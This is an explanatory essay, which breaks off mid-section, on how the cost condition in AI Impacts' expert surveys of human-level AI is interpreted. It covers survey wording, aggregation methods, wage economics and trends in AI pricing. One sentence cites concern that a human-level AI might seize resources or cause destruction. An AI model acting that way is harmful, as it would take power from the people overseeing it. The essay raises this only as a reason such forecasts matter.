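# How the "better and more cheaply" condition is read in expert surveys and forecasts of human-level AI

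## What did the surveys ask, and what did they find?

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will be able to do what people can do. They come from surveys of researchers, forecasting platforms and individual analysts. Anyone making one must first decide what "human level" means. Definitions differ in how many tasks the machine must master and how well it must do them. Some also include a cost condition, which requires the machine to do the work for less than a human worker would cost. This condition could make the forecast date much later, because a machine may do a job well enough years before it does the job cheaply.

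AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, put much the same questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In every wave, respondents estimated when machines will be able to do all tasks "better and more cheaply" than people, and their estimates have circulated widely. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, writes in the project's *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the paper on the first wave was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017.

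### Who answered

The first wave went to people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted responded, or 21%. The 2022 wave drew on the same two conferences and had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the 2023 wave widened the pool to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses, 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted.

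AI Impacts published its report on the fourth wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents were left for analysis. AI Impacts calls this wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents of the year before.

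When few people respond to a survey, those with strong views may be overrepresented. AI Impacts tries to counter this by paying respondents about $50 each, sending reminders and keeping the invitation vague (in 2023, it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress"). It also tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. AI Impacts still found that researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to take part in 2023, and that they expected human-level machines sooner, so their underrepresentation makes the overall date later. The 2024 sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

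Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's course. Whether a machine is cheaper than a human worker depends in part on such factors, including the price of electricity and chips and the worker's wage.

### The definitions

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives its main definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on the first page of questions. According to the first of the definition's three sentences, HLMI has arrived when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Machines must be both better and cheaper, so one that operated more skilfully than any surgeon but at three times a surgeon's price would fail the test.

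The second sentence required respondents to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous". The example given is being accepted as a jury member. A court may refuse a machine juror however clever or cheap it is. Without this exception, a single such task could prevent HLMI from ever being reached.

The third sentence is "Think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI therefore counts as achieved even if employers keep their human staff out of habit or regulators forbid the machines. The cost condition still applies, because the definition requires that the machines would do the work for less if somebody ran them, whether or not firms have bought them. Respondents then had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and say how likely HLMI was to exist by various dates.

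The cost condition dates from 2016, when Grace and colleagues wanted to capture the familiar notion of human-level or general AI. They consulted all previous surveys of AI experts and modelled their definition on one by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which described a machine able to practise most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They made this more demanding by changing most professions to every task and "at least as well" to "better", and by requiring the machine to be more cost-effective too. They remarked that, all else being equal, surveys with less demanding definitions should give earlier dates. They said they were interested in consequences, because AI would change society profoundly if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively. That is a reason to ask about the economics of AI, but not obviously a reason to treat the answer as a date for human-level ability.

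A smaller, randomly chosen group of respondents answered questions about occupations instead of tasks (774 people in 2023, compared with 1,714 for HLMI). An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". The jury exception and the feasibility instruction follow, in nearly the same words as in the HLMI question. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more ...".

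The cost condition is the same for tasks and occupations, but the verbs differ slightly. HLMI requires that machines "can" do the work, and respondents are asked about "HLMI existing", while FAOL requires only that somebody could build such machines. Read strictly, this makes FAOL easier to reach in this one respect, yet respondents in every wave have predicted that it would come decades later than HLMI.

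The wording of the HLMI definition seems not to have changed in substance between waves. Its first sentence appears in the 2016 paper, in the 2022 questionnaire and in the paper on 2022 and 2023, and Portfolio paraphrases it in the same terms for 2024. The 2016 paper leaves out the other two sentences, which give the jury exception and the feasibility instruction. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of the 2023 questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022, and the exceptions that Grace lists elsewhere are new questions and small updates to the descriptions of narrow tasks. The 2016 survey therefore very probably included all three sentences.

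### Two meanings of "feasible"

Later in the questionnaire, respondents considered narrow tasks such as translating speech, proving theorems and playing computer games. AI Impacts defined one of these tasks as "feasible" if at least one of the "best resourced labs" could have a machine doing it in under a year, whether or not the lab would choose to.

This standard has no cost condition. The lab may spend any amount on engineers, hardware and power, as long as it could finish within the year. The task descriptions set a level of quality, and sometimes of speed, but no limit on cost. Laundry, for instance, has to be folded "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". If a robot managed this but cost $500 an hour to run, folding laundry would be feasible in the sense of the fifth page. HLMI would not have arrived, because "every task" includes folding laundry and the shop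 assistant would still be far cheaper.

The survey therefore uses two standards. Only the quality of the service counts for telephone banking, because it is a narrow task, but in retail sales, which is an occupation, the machine must also be cheaper than the salesperson.

The difference is easy to miss because both kinds of question use the same vocabulary. Respondents read "Think feasibility" on the first page, which did not explain the term, and the explanation on the fifth page applies only to the narrow tasks. Grace and colleagues use "feasible" in their headings for both kinds of question, and they plot tasks, occupations and HLMI in a single chart. They warn in the caption that the three groups of questions have different formats, which may influence the answers.

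Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% year (the year by which a forecast gives the milestone an even chance) moved earlier by an average of one year for the 32 narrow tasks included in both surveys, and by thirteen years for HLMI. This difference can't safely be attributed to cost, because most of the narrow tasks were already forecast to be within ten years and had little room to move, while HLMI covers everything people do, including whatever respondents think hardest.

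Another question in ESPAI also leaves cost out. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to "roughly human level abilities" their own research area had covered since they joined it, and Grace and colleagues extrapolated from these answers, assuming progress would continue at the same average rate. In 2023, the median projection was 19 years to human level, compared with 24 for the direct HLMI question. A cost condition would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is only weak evidence of its effect, because a forecast for one research area should be earlier than a forecast for every task, whatever the machines cost.

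AI Impacts also mentioned cost in a follow-up question about what happens after HLMI. It asked how soon machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions, and explained the phrase as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". HLMI requires machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers, but either advantage, if vast, is enough for this later milestone. Machines no more skilled than those of HLMI would therefore qualify if they became cheap enough.

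### From three answers to one date

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, using one of two framings throughout. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the number of years until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability of HLMI within set periods. These periods are 10, 25 and 50 years in the 2016 paper, while in the 2022 questionnaire they are 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI and 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL.

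Both framings measure the same beliefs, so a consistent forecaster would give compatible answers to both, but real respondents do not. In 2023, people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The fixed-years framing also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording that should not change them. Nobody knows which framing gives the better forecast, so the team combines them with equal weight. The 17-year gap between the framings is larger than the whole drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. Because a change of framing can double the estimate, any influence of the cost condition is hard to detect.

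The next step turns each person's three points into a curve. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, with two adjustable parameters that set how soon the probability climbs and how steeply. Write *F*(*t*) for the probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years. If a respondent gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the fit chooses the parameters that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

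(*F*(*t*₁) − *p*₁)² + (*F*(*t*₂) − *p*₂)² + (*F*(*t*₃) − *p*₃)²

The team then averages the curves of all *N* respondents, year by year:

*F̄*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *N*

The published 50% year is the point at which this average curve crosses 50%. Because the curve averages probabilities, that year need not match the mean or median of the respondents' own 50% dates. For example, three imaginary respondents might have 50% dates 10, 20 and 100 years away. The mean of their dates is 43 years and the median is 20. If each has the simplest gamma curve, in which the probability that human-level AI has not yet arrived halves at regular intervals, their average curve crosses 50% after about 23 years. The choice of summary matters less in the real data. When Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 result with the medians of a similar survey, they gave their own figure as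 2057, four years earlier than the aggregate.

Every gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually, so it can't exactly represent a respondent who believes that machines will never do *every* task more cheaply than people, or who doubts that they will ever be good enough. Such a respondent can appear only as someone who expects HLMI very late.

### The dates

The table gives the aggregate forecasts for HLMI.

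| Wave | When respondents answered | Respondents in the wave | 50% year for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The 2022 survey has two entries because of changes in data processing. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in a footnote to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the 2023 results, that they first reported 2059, and that small changes to the code and better data cleaning then shifted the aggregate to 2060. Portfolio, whose account of the fourth wave is the source for 2042, still gives 2059.

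The date for a 50% chance of HLMI barely moved for six years, then fell by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were about sixteen months apart. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since Grace and colleagues found it highly significant (p = .0001) among respondents given fixed probabilities. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 does not seem to explain it either, since people from the four added venues held opinions similar to those from the original two. The date for a 10% chance moved later and then earlier, from 2025 (nine years off) in the 2016 survey to 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023.

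The latest figure, 2042, is based on what researchers thought in December 2024, 21 months before publication, so it doesn't reflect any developments in AI since then.

The definition of HLMI stayed the same, so a change of wording cannot explain the fall from 2061 to 2042. HLMI requires machines to do every task both better and more cheaply, so a researcher might give an earlier date because they expect more capable machines, cheaper ones, or both. The three pairs of numbers do not show which. Respondents could explain their answers only in the questionnaire's optional comment boxes on how they had interpreted the question and which considerations had mattered to them.

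## What does "better and more cheaply" require if taken literally?

Grace and colleagues included cost in their definition because of AI's social consequences, many of which depend on price. For example, a machine that could do everything an accountant does but cost ten billion dollars a year to run would put no accountants out of work.

Before the survey, AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) distinguished AI that can reproduce a human at any cost and speed from AI that can replace one because it is as cheap as a person and works in the same situations. Human-level AI at any cost matters for how people will respond to such machines, and for whether one might seize resources or cause destruction. Human-level AI at human cost matters for employment, very fast economic growth and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost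 AI* (Grace, 2015) says that the first could plausibly come years before the second, and that people often imagine the two arriving together because they don't distinguish them.

The survey is about AI at human cost, but its condition is stricter than that phrase suggests. Machines must be better and cheaper than human workers, whereas AI Impacts had only required them to be as good and as cheap. The wording also doesn't specify which workers the machines must be better and cheaper than, or what counts towards the machines' price.

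### Which worker, and which wage?

The definition of HLMI doesn't specify which "human workers" count. They could be the typical workers in a trade, the best ones, or whoever holds the jobs now. The survey is more precise about its narrow tasks, comparing machines with the median shop employee at folding laundry, the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds*, and a novice at an unfamiliar computer game.

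The choice of which workers to compare against matters because good workers tend to charge more. Suppose a typical translator charges $400 for a document, the best in the field charges $2,000 and a careless one charges $100. A machine that costs $300 per document and translates better than the typical translator, though not as well as the best, is better and cheaper than the person most customers would have hired. But if "human workers" means all of them, the machine is neither better nor cheaper, because the best translator does better work and the careless one charges less.

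Wages also differ between countries. Eight hours of work cost $400 at $50 an hour, but only $24 at $3 an hour. A machine that does the job for $40 is far cheaper than a worker in the richer country but more expensive than one in the poorer country. Its cost equals a worker's at a wage of $5 an hour. A strict reading of the definition would require machines to undercut the lowest-paid competent worker anywhere in the world. Respondents may well think of wages in their own country, but the question does not specify which country's wages to use.

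### What counts towards the machine's price?

The price of running a machine is only part of what an employer pays. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), an economic model of automation, counts the full cost of an acceptable result, including failed attempts and human checking. For a task that takes a person one hour at wage *w*, a firm uses AI when

*pk*/*γ* + *wv* ≤ *w*

Here *p* is the price of a unit of computing power, *k* is the amount the task requires (including retries), *γ* is the AI's efficiency, and *v* is the hours people spend reviewing and correcting the result. If *v* reaches one hour, checking the work takes as long as doing it, and the machine can't save money even if computing is free.

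A machine might do the $400 job for $40 in computing costs. If a person paid $50 an hour must check the result for two hours, the total is $140, which still saves the employer $260. If the check takes seven and a half hours, the total is $415, more than the original $400. But the definition of HLMI refers to "unaided" machines, which seems to rule out both arrangements, including the $140 one that any sensible employer would adopt. To meet the definition, a machine has to be reliable enough to use without a human checker, or other machines have to check its work.

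The comparison also depends on reliability. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds the cost of risk to both sides, so that AI replaces a worker only if its price plus its risk penalty is lower than the worker's. Suppose the price of a job is $400 for a person and $40 for a machine, but mistakes add an average of $20 to the person's cost and $400 to the machine's. The person then costs $420 in all and the machine $440. One respondent might treat the machine's errors as a sign that it is worse, another as an addition to its cost. The machine fails either way if its work is worse overall. A machine that usually does better work than a person but occasionally makes a ruinous mistake is harder to judge.

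The words "every task" also cause difficulty because they suggest that each task has its own price. Tasks are often steps in a longer piece of work, and passing work back and forth between people and machines is costly. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the cheapest arrangement may give AI a step that a person could do more cheaply in isolation. This can happen however large the person's advantage is, if the neighbouring steps suit AI well enough. A company could therefore automate a whole job before machines were cheaper at every task within it.

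### Four machines for a $400 job

Suppose everyone agrees to compare machines with a worker who takes eight hours at $50 an hour, and agrees on what to include in a machine's price. The table shows which of four machines would count under the literal wording and under three looser readings.

| Machine | Better and cheaper (the literal wording) | At least as good, at any cost | At least as good, for $400 or less | Better or cheaper |
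|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better, at $900 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equal, at $40 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worse, at $40 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Better, at $40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the machine that is better and costs $40 meets the literal wording. The $900 machine fails only on price, so someone asking whether AI has reached human ability would say that it has. The cost lag is the time it takes for the price to fall from $900 to below $400. The same machine would pass without any fall in price if the worker earned more than $112.50 an hour.

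The equal machine at $40 fails the condition because it is not "better", although it would save the employer $360 on every job. This is a problem for a definition meant to capture social consequences, since such a machine would threaten the worker's job. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that machines of equal ability are the right ones to study for predicting automation, because weaker machines are unlikely to replace people and stronger ones will probably become economically attractive only later. On that view, the word "better" also delays the date when the definition is met, separately from the cost condition. The delay might be short, because the employer could run the equal machine nine times for $360. If choosing the best of the nine attempts gave better work than the employee's, the machine would pass, provided that the choosing cost less than $40.

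AI Impacts is less sure that weaker machines pose no threat. Its example is a machine that gives slightly worse haircuts so cheaply that it replaces every hairdresser. If such machines don't count as human-level, people may lose all their jobs before human-level AI arrives. If they do, it is hard to say how much worse the haircuts can be before the machine no longer counts. AI Impacts rejects counting a machine as human-level whenever a buyer would prefer what it produces, because many ordinary machines already meet that test.

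A hurried reader could arrive at something close to the reading in the table's last column, though it may look too lax for anyone to adopt. If the only machines on the market were the better one at $900 and the worse one at $40, it would be true that machines can do the job better and that machines can do it more cheaply, but no single machine would do both. The plural "machines" naturally allows one machine to cut hair and another to draft contracts, and HLMI does not require a single system that does everything. But it would be a stretch to let one machine meet the quality requirement and another meet the cost requirement for the same task.

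### The price of a machine nobody has deployed

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects several obstacles to keep people in work after machines match them in ability and cost. The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" makes sense for many of them, because they don't change what a machine can do or what it costs to run. For example, customers may distrust machines, the law may require a human judge or doctor, and some professionals may keep their jobs as a "human veneer", passing on advice that AI has produced.

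But price depends partly on adoption, because some costs per job fall as people use the machine more. Suppose the better machine costs $40 per job to run and $100 million to train. The total cost per job is $140 if the machine does a million jobs and $1,040 if it does 100,000. It is cheaper than the $400 worker only if it does more than about 278,000 jobs, so a respondent who includes training has to guess how widely people would use the machine, even though respondents are told to disregard adoption. A respondent who counts only running costs avoids this problem, but leaves out the cost of training, which every developer must pay.

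For hardware, too, a respondent could use the price of the first machine off the line or the price after a decade of mass production. When Korinek wrote, one of Nvidia's leading AI chips cost around $60,000, partly because few factories could make such chips. He was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years, and he expected robots to get cheaper in the same way. The later price seems closer to the spirit of the instruction, but using it requires forecasting an industry that does not yet exist.

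Wide use of AI can also push up the price of computing. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, all producers draw on the same computing infrastructure, and a higher price for computing means that fewer tasks go to AI. This matters a great deal for a definition that covers every task. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a study of the economy after full automation, puts the world's peak computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. At those figures, all the world's computers could match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. AI may not need as many operations as a brain to do the same work. Still, if somebody discovered tomorrow how to automate every task, there might be far too little computing power to automate them all at once, even if it were cheap enough for any one of them.

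Restrepo avoids the difficulty by keeping price out of his definition. In his model, AGI is the knowledge of how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing, however large. That knowledge makes automation feasible, but not necessarily practical or efficient. His use of "feasible" resembles ESPAI's standard for narrow tasks.

### The moving wage

The worker's wage can change, just as the machine's price can. If a machine that matches the worker becomes available at $40 for eight hours, and workers would rather take a pay cut than lose their jobs, their wage could fall from $50 an hour to $5. A person would then also cost $40 for eight hours, so the machine would no longer be cheaper, even though its price and performance had not changed.

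Economic models of automation contain this effect. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), firms can use AI or replaceable workers for the same work and choose whichever costs less. Before AI is competitive, they hire people. During the transition they use both, and the wage of the replaceable workers equals the price of AI. AI is strictly cheaper only after those workers have all moved to another activity, which in this model is building AI.

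Restrepo's model gives an even stranger result. Once computing is plentiful, a worker's pay can't stay above the cost of the computing needed to replace them, because employers would switch to machines. It does not fall to zero either, since hiring the person frees computing power for other uses. For workers who compete with AI at the most computationally demanding task they can do, the long-run wage is

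wage = *A* × *C*

where *A* is the value of a unit of computing and *C* is the number of units needed to replicate that task. The right-hand side is also what the machine costs, so the two are equally expensive. Other workers do jobs that the economy can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality, and that nobody has bothered to automate because the people doing them cost less than the machines would. An economy in Restrepo's model could therefore have fully developed AGI and abundant computing, and still fail the HLMI definition, if "more cheaply" refers to the wages people earn at the time.

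The result of the literal test can thus depend on whether it uses wages from before or after AI learns the work. Restrepo considers a case in which the pace of progress in algorithms, rather than a shortage of computing, limits automation. When AI masters the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, their wage drops suddenly to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. The machine costs less than the workers' old wage but no less than their new one.

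Wages have a lower limit, since people need to live and can refuse work that pays too little. The forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the market wage for much human labour could settle below subsistence. A machine that costs less than any wage a person would accept is cheaper under every reading. Until machines are that cheap, the definition works best if respondents hold wages at the level they would have reached without competition from machines. Most respondents probably do this without thinking about it, but neither the HLMI question nor the one about occupations includes this instruction.

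### Why cheaper machines need not leave people without work

Economists commonly argue that HLMI would not necessarily end paid work, even if machines did everything better and for less money. The argument rests on the difference between absolute and comparative advantage. A producer has an absolute advantage in a task if it gets more done than another producer with the same resources, such as an hour of time. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other things to do the task.

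Suppose that in one hour a machine can draft twenty contracts or prepare four lessons, while a person can draft one contract or prepare one lesson, all of the same quality. The machine has an absolute advantage in both tasks. But in the time it takes to prepare one lesson, the machine could draft five contracts, while a person could draft only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in lessons. If machine time is scarce, it makes sense to have people prepare lessons so that the machines can draft contracts.

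When machine time rents for $40 an hour, a machine-made lesson costs $10, so nobody will pay a person more than $10 for the hour it takes them to prepare one. At the old wage of $50 an hour, machines do both tasks more cheaply and people have no work. Once the wage falls below $10, people have work again, but machines no longer prepare lessons more cheaply. In this example, comparative advantage keeps people employed only by lowering their wage. If the rent for machine time then falls to $4 an hour, the most a person can earn is $1 an hour.

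The economics blogger Noah Smith brought this reasoning to a wide audience in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), where he called comparative advantage subtle but "incredibly powerful". Many readers took him to be promising good jobs for everyone however capable AI became. When he republished the post two years later, he replied that he had said only that this was possible. Korinek, who cites the post, accepts that humans and machines will always be able to gain from trade, but objects that we can't infer from this how much each side will gain. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in some uses, but the engine ruined their economic value.

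Restrepo is more hopeful about total pay. He argues that a group of workers could in principle withdraw and produce as people did before AI, which would give them what they earned then. A competitive economy puts people where they add most to output, so those who stay must earn at least as much on average. Some may still be much worse off, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero as computing grows. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if the workers who withdraw have to compete with AI for land or other scarce resources.

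Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply to Restrepo in *Discussion* that it is much less certain that workers would benefit. They note that the relevant starting point is today's partly automated economy, and that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth. These objections seem strong because Restrepo's comparison is with an economy that has no computing.

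*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as automation advances. In the model, automation at first raises wages by making the economy more productive. In the baseline scenario, which reaches full automation within twenty years, wages then collapse before the last task is automated. The social consequences that motivated the cost condition could therefore begin well before machines met it for every task.

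People may also keep jobs that are valued because a human does them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Thompson and colleagues mention athletes, since spectators pay to see their struggle and achievement. Korinek and Suh find that if there are enough such jobs, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. Because HLMI's jury exception leaves these jobs out, its literal condition could be met without mass unemployment. If people can earn a good living as judges and athletes, they don't need to accept lower pay elsewhere, so machines can remain strictly cheaper at everything else.

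Another human advantage, skill at coordinating teams, would fit the exception less neatly. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people can earn more than it costs to rent an AI that far exceeds them in every domain, if they are valuable enough as coordinators. But coordinating a team is itself a task, and being human is not obviously an intrinsic advantage in it. If people still did it better than machines, HLMI would not have been reached, however cheaply machines did everything else.

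## How much later would the cost condition put the date?

The $900 machine in the example above does better work than the $400 worker but still fails the HLMI test. How long it keeps failing depends on how much more it costs than the worker and how fast its cost falls.

### One task

Let *C* be the machine's cost when it first does a task well enough, *W* the cost of having a person do it, and *g* the factor by which the machine's cost falls each year. If *g* is 10, the machine costs a tenth as much after one year and a hundredth as much after two. After *t* years it costs *C*/*g*ᵗ, and it draws level with the worker when *C*/*g*ᵗ = *W*. Solving for the time gives the cost lag:

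*L* = ln(*C*/*W*) / ln(*g*)

If *C* is at or below *W*, the lag is zero. For the $900 machine, *C*/*W* is 2.25, so the lag is about four months if its cost falls tenfold a year and 3.6 years if its cost falls by 20% a year (*g* = 1.25).

The next table gives the lag in years for larger gaps. These are illustrations, not estimates.

| Yearly fall in the machine's cost | *C* is 10 times *W* | *C* is 100 times *W* | *C* is 10,000 times *W* |
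|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (*g* = 1.25) | 10.3 | 20.6 | 41.3 |
| Fivefold (*g* = 5) | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Tenfold (*g* = 10) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Fiftyfold (*g* = 50) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A robot that costs ten times as much as a worker would take about ten years to match the worker's cost if it got 20% cheaper each year. Software that starts at a hundred times the worker's cost would take only two years if its cost fell tenfold each year.

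The date depends on the logarithm of the starting cost, *C*, so an error in *C* has a limited effect. If the cost falls tenfold each year, misjudging *C* by a factor of ten moves the date by one year. An error in *g* can move it by decades.

The formula also holds the worker's wage constant. If wages rose by 2% a year, the robot's lag would shrink from 10.3 years to 9.5, and the software's lag would hardly change.

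### Every task

HLMI requires machines to be cheaper at every task, so its date is the latest one on the list. If machines first do task *i* well enough in year *T*ᵢ, and the lag for that task is *L*ᵢ, then

date with the cost condition = the largest value of *T*ᵢ + *L*ᵢ

date without it = the largest value of *T*ᵢ

Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the economy had only three tasks.

| Task | First done well enough | Lag | Cheaper than a person |
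|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting contracts | 2028 | 2 years | 2030 |
| Cleaning houses | 2036 | 10 years | 2046 |
| Running a research programme | 2042 | 1 year | 2043 |

The date is 2042 without the cost condition and 2046 with it. The condition adds only four years, although the cleaning robot takes ten to become cheap, because machines couldn't yet run a research programme for the first six anyway. If robots had learned to clean by 2030, they would have been cheap by 2040, and the condition would have added only the one year that the research programme takes to become cheap.

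In general, the cost condition delays the date by at least the lag for the last task that machines master and at most the longest lag for any task. A long lag on a task that machines master early may not delay it at all.

The date of first success also depends on how much somebody is willing to spend. A company that runs a model at enormous expense may show that it can do a task two years before anyone could have done it for a reasonable sum. The lag is then two years longer because the first success came earlier, while the date on which the machine becomes cheaper than a person stays the same. Such spending therefore changes the date only under a definition without a cost condition.

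### How fast does AI get cheaper?

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes. Epoch AI, a research group, fitted trends to the lowest price per token at which any model reached a given score on each of six benchmarks, or standard tests. Depending on the benchmark and the score, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. Phi 4, released in December 2024, cost $0.12 and scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. The fastest falls all began after January 2024, and Epoch AI was less sure that those would last.

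Epoch AI left reasoning models out of this analysis. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they may be cheap per token and expensive per answer. The lag formula needs the cost of a finished task, which is roughly

cost per finished task = *p* × *n* / *s*

where *p* is the price per token, *n* the number of tokens per attempt and *s* the share of attempts that succeed. If the price per token falls tenfold while the number of tokens rises fivefold, the finished task only halves in cost. The equation assumes that the user can spot a failed attempt for free and try again, which flatters the machine.

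*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows how much *n* and *s* matter when AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, fix software problems. At the Kimi K3 model's list prices and the highest effort level, output made up 2.5% of the tokens but half of the bill. Most of the other tokens were input that the system had already stored, which is much cheaper. On one of the five problems, agents working from the original description succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. At 47%, a user needs about 2.1 attempts per success, so low effort saves money only if each attempt costs less than half as much. Structured descriptions of the same problem raised the overall success rate to 99.6%. If a person has to write them, the price should include that person's time, and the machine is not quite "unaided".

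Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the token problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value. The result was similar for science, mathematics and software engineering, though they had only 21 data points for software engineering. They attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

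A later study by the research group that produced the token figures found a somewhat faster fall in price. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. The fall slows over time, according to a summary of the work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The cost of a newly reached score falls by a factor of 75 a year at first, but by a factor of only 4.7 a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

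The formula for the lag treats *g* as fixed, so it does not account for this slowdown. A hundredfold gap would close in about 1.1 years at the early rate and three years at the later one. Small gaps close while prices are still falling fast, but large ones take longer than they would at the average rate.

Two other studies find much slower price declines. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the price per token halves every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These figures probably understate how fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper, because they track product classes, and today's economy models are much more capable than those of a few years ago.

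*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a model of constant quality changed between January 2025 and July 2026. That price fell by about 40% a year, which makes *g* about 1.7. The uncertainty is large, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 10% a year to one of about 59%, and the index did not fall in the last seven months of the period.

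The next table puts these rates into the lag formula for a machine that starts at a hundred times the worker's cost.

| Source | What gets cheaper | Factor per year | Lag for a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model with a given score | 50 (median) | 1.2 years |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score | 13 | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run with a given score | 5 to 10 | 2 to 2.9 years |
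| Du | Tokens from economy and mid-range models | 1.9 and 1.6 | 7.3 and 10.3 years |
| Zhu | Tokens from the average model, at constant quality | 1.7 | 9 years |

The second and third rows fit the cost condition best, because it is met as soon as any one machine is good and cheap enough, and an employer doesn't have to pay the average price. Zhu similarly distinguishes tracking the cheapest models from building an index for the whole market, but adds that even the lowest prices in the data fell more slowly than the other studies report.

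The fast rates may also be too high, because a small, cheap model trained on questions from an old benchmark may match the score of an older, more expensive model without matching its ability. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that the capability scale depends on and found irregularities consistent with such training in six. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the estimated price fall by more than half under two of the three statistical treatments.

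The price of finished tasks is even less certain. Zhu built three series for it. Two rose and one fell, but none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The revised paper withdraws an earlier result on these prices. The estimates are uncertain because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Zhu's data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest, so they can't refute the factor of 13.

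Nils Lehr raised a different objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. He pointed out that AI companies have been making large losses with investors' money, so some of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. A machine that costs an employer less than a worker because of this subsidy may not stay cheaper once the investors want their money back.

### How expensive is the first success?

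The studies above measure *g*. The formula's other term, *C*/*W*, varies too much between tasks for any single figure to represent it, as OpenAI's early reasoning models show.

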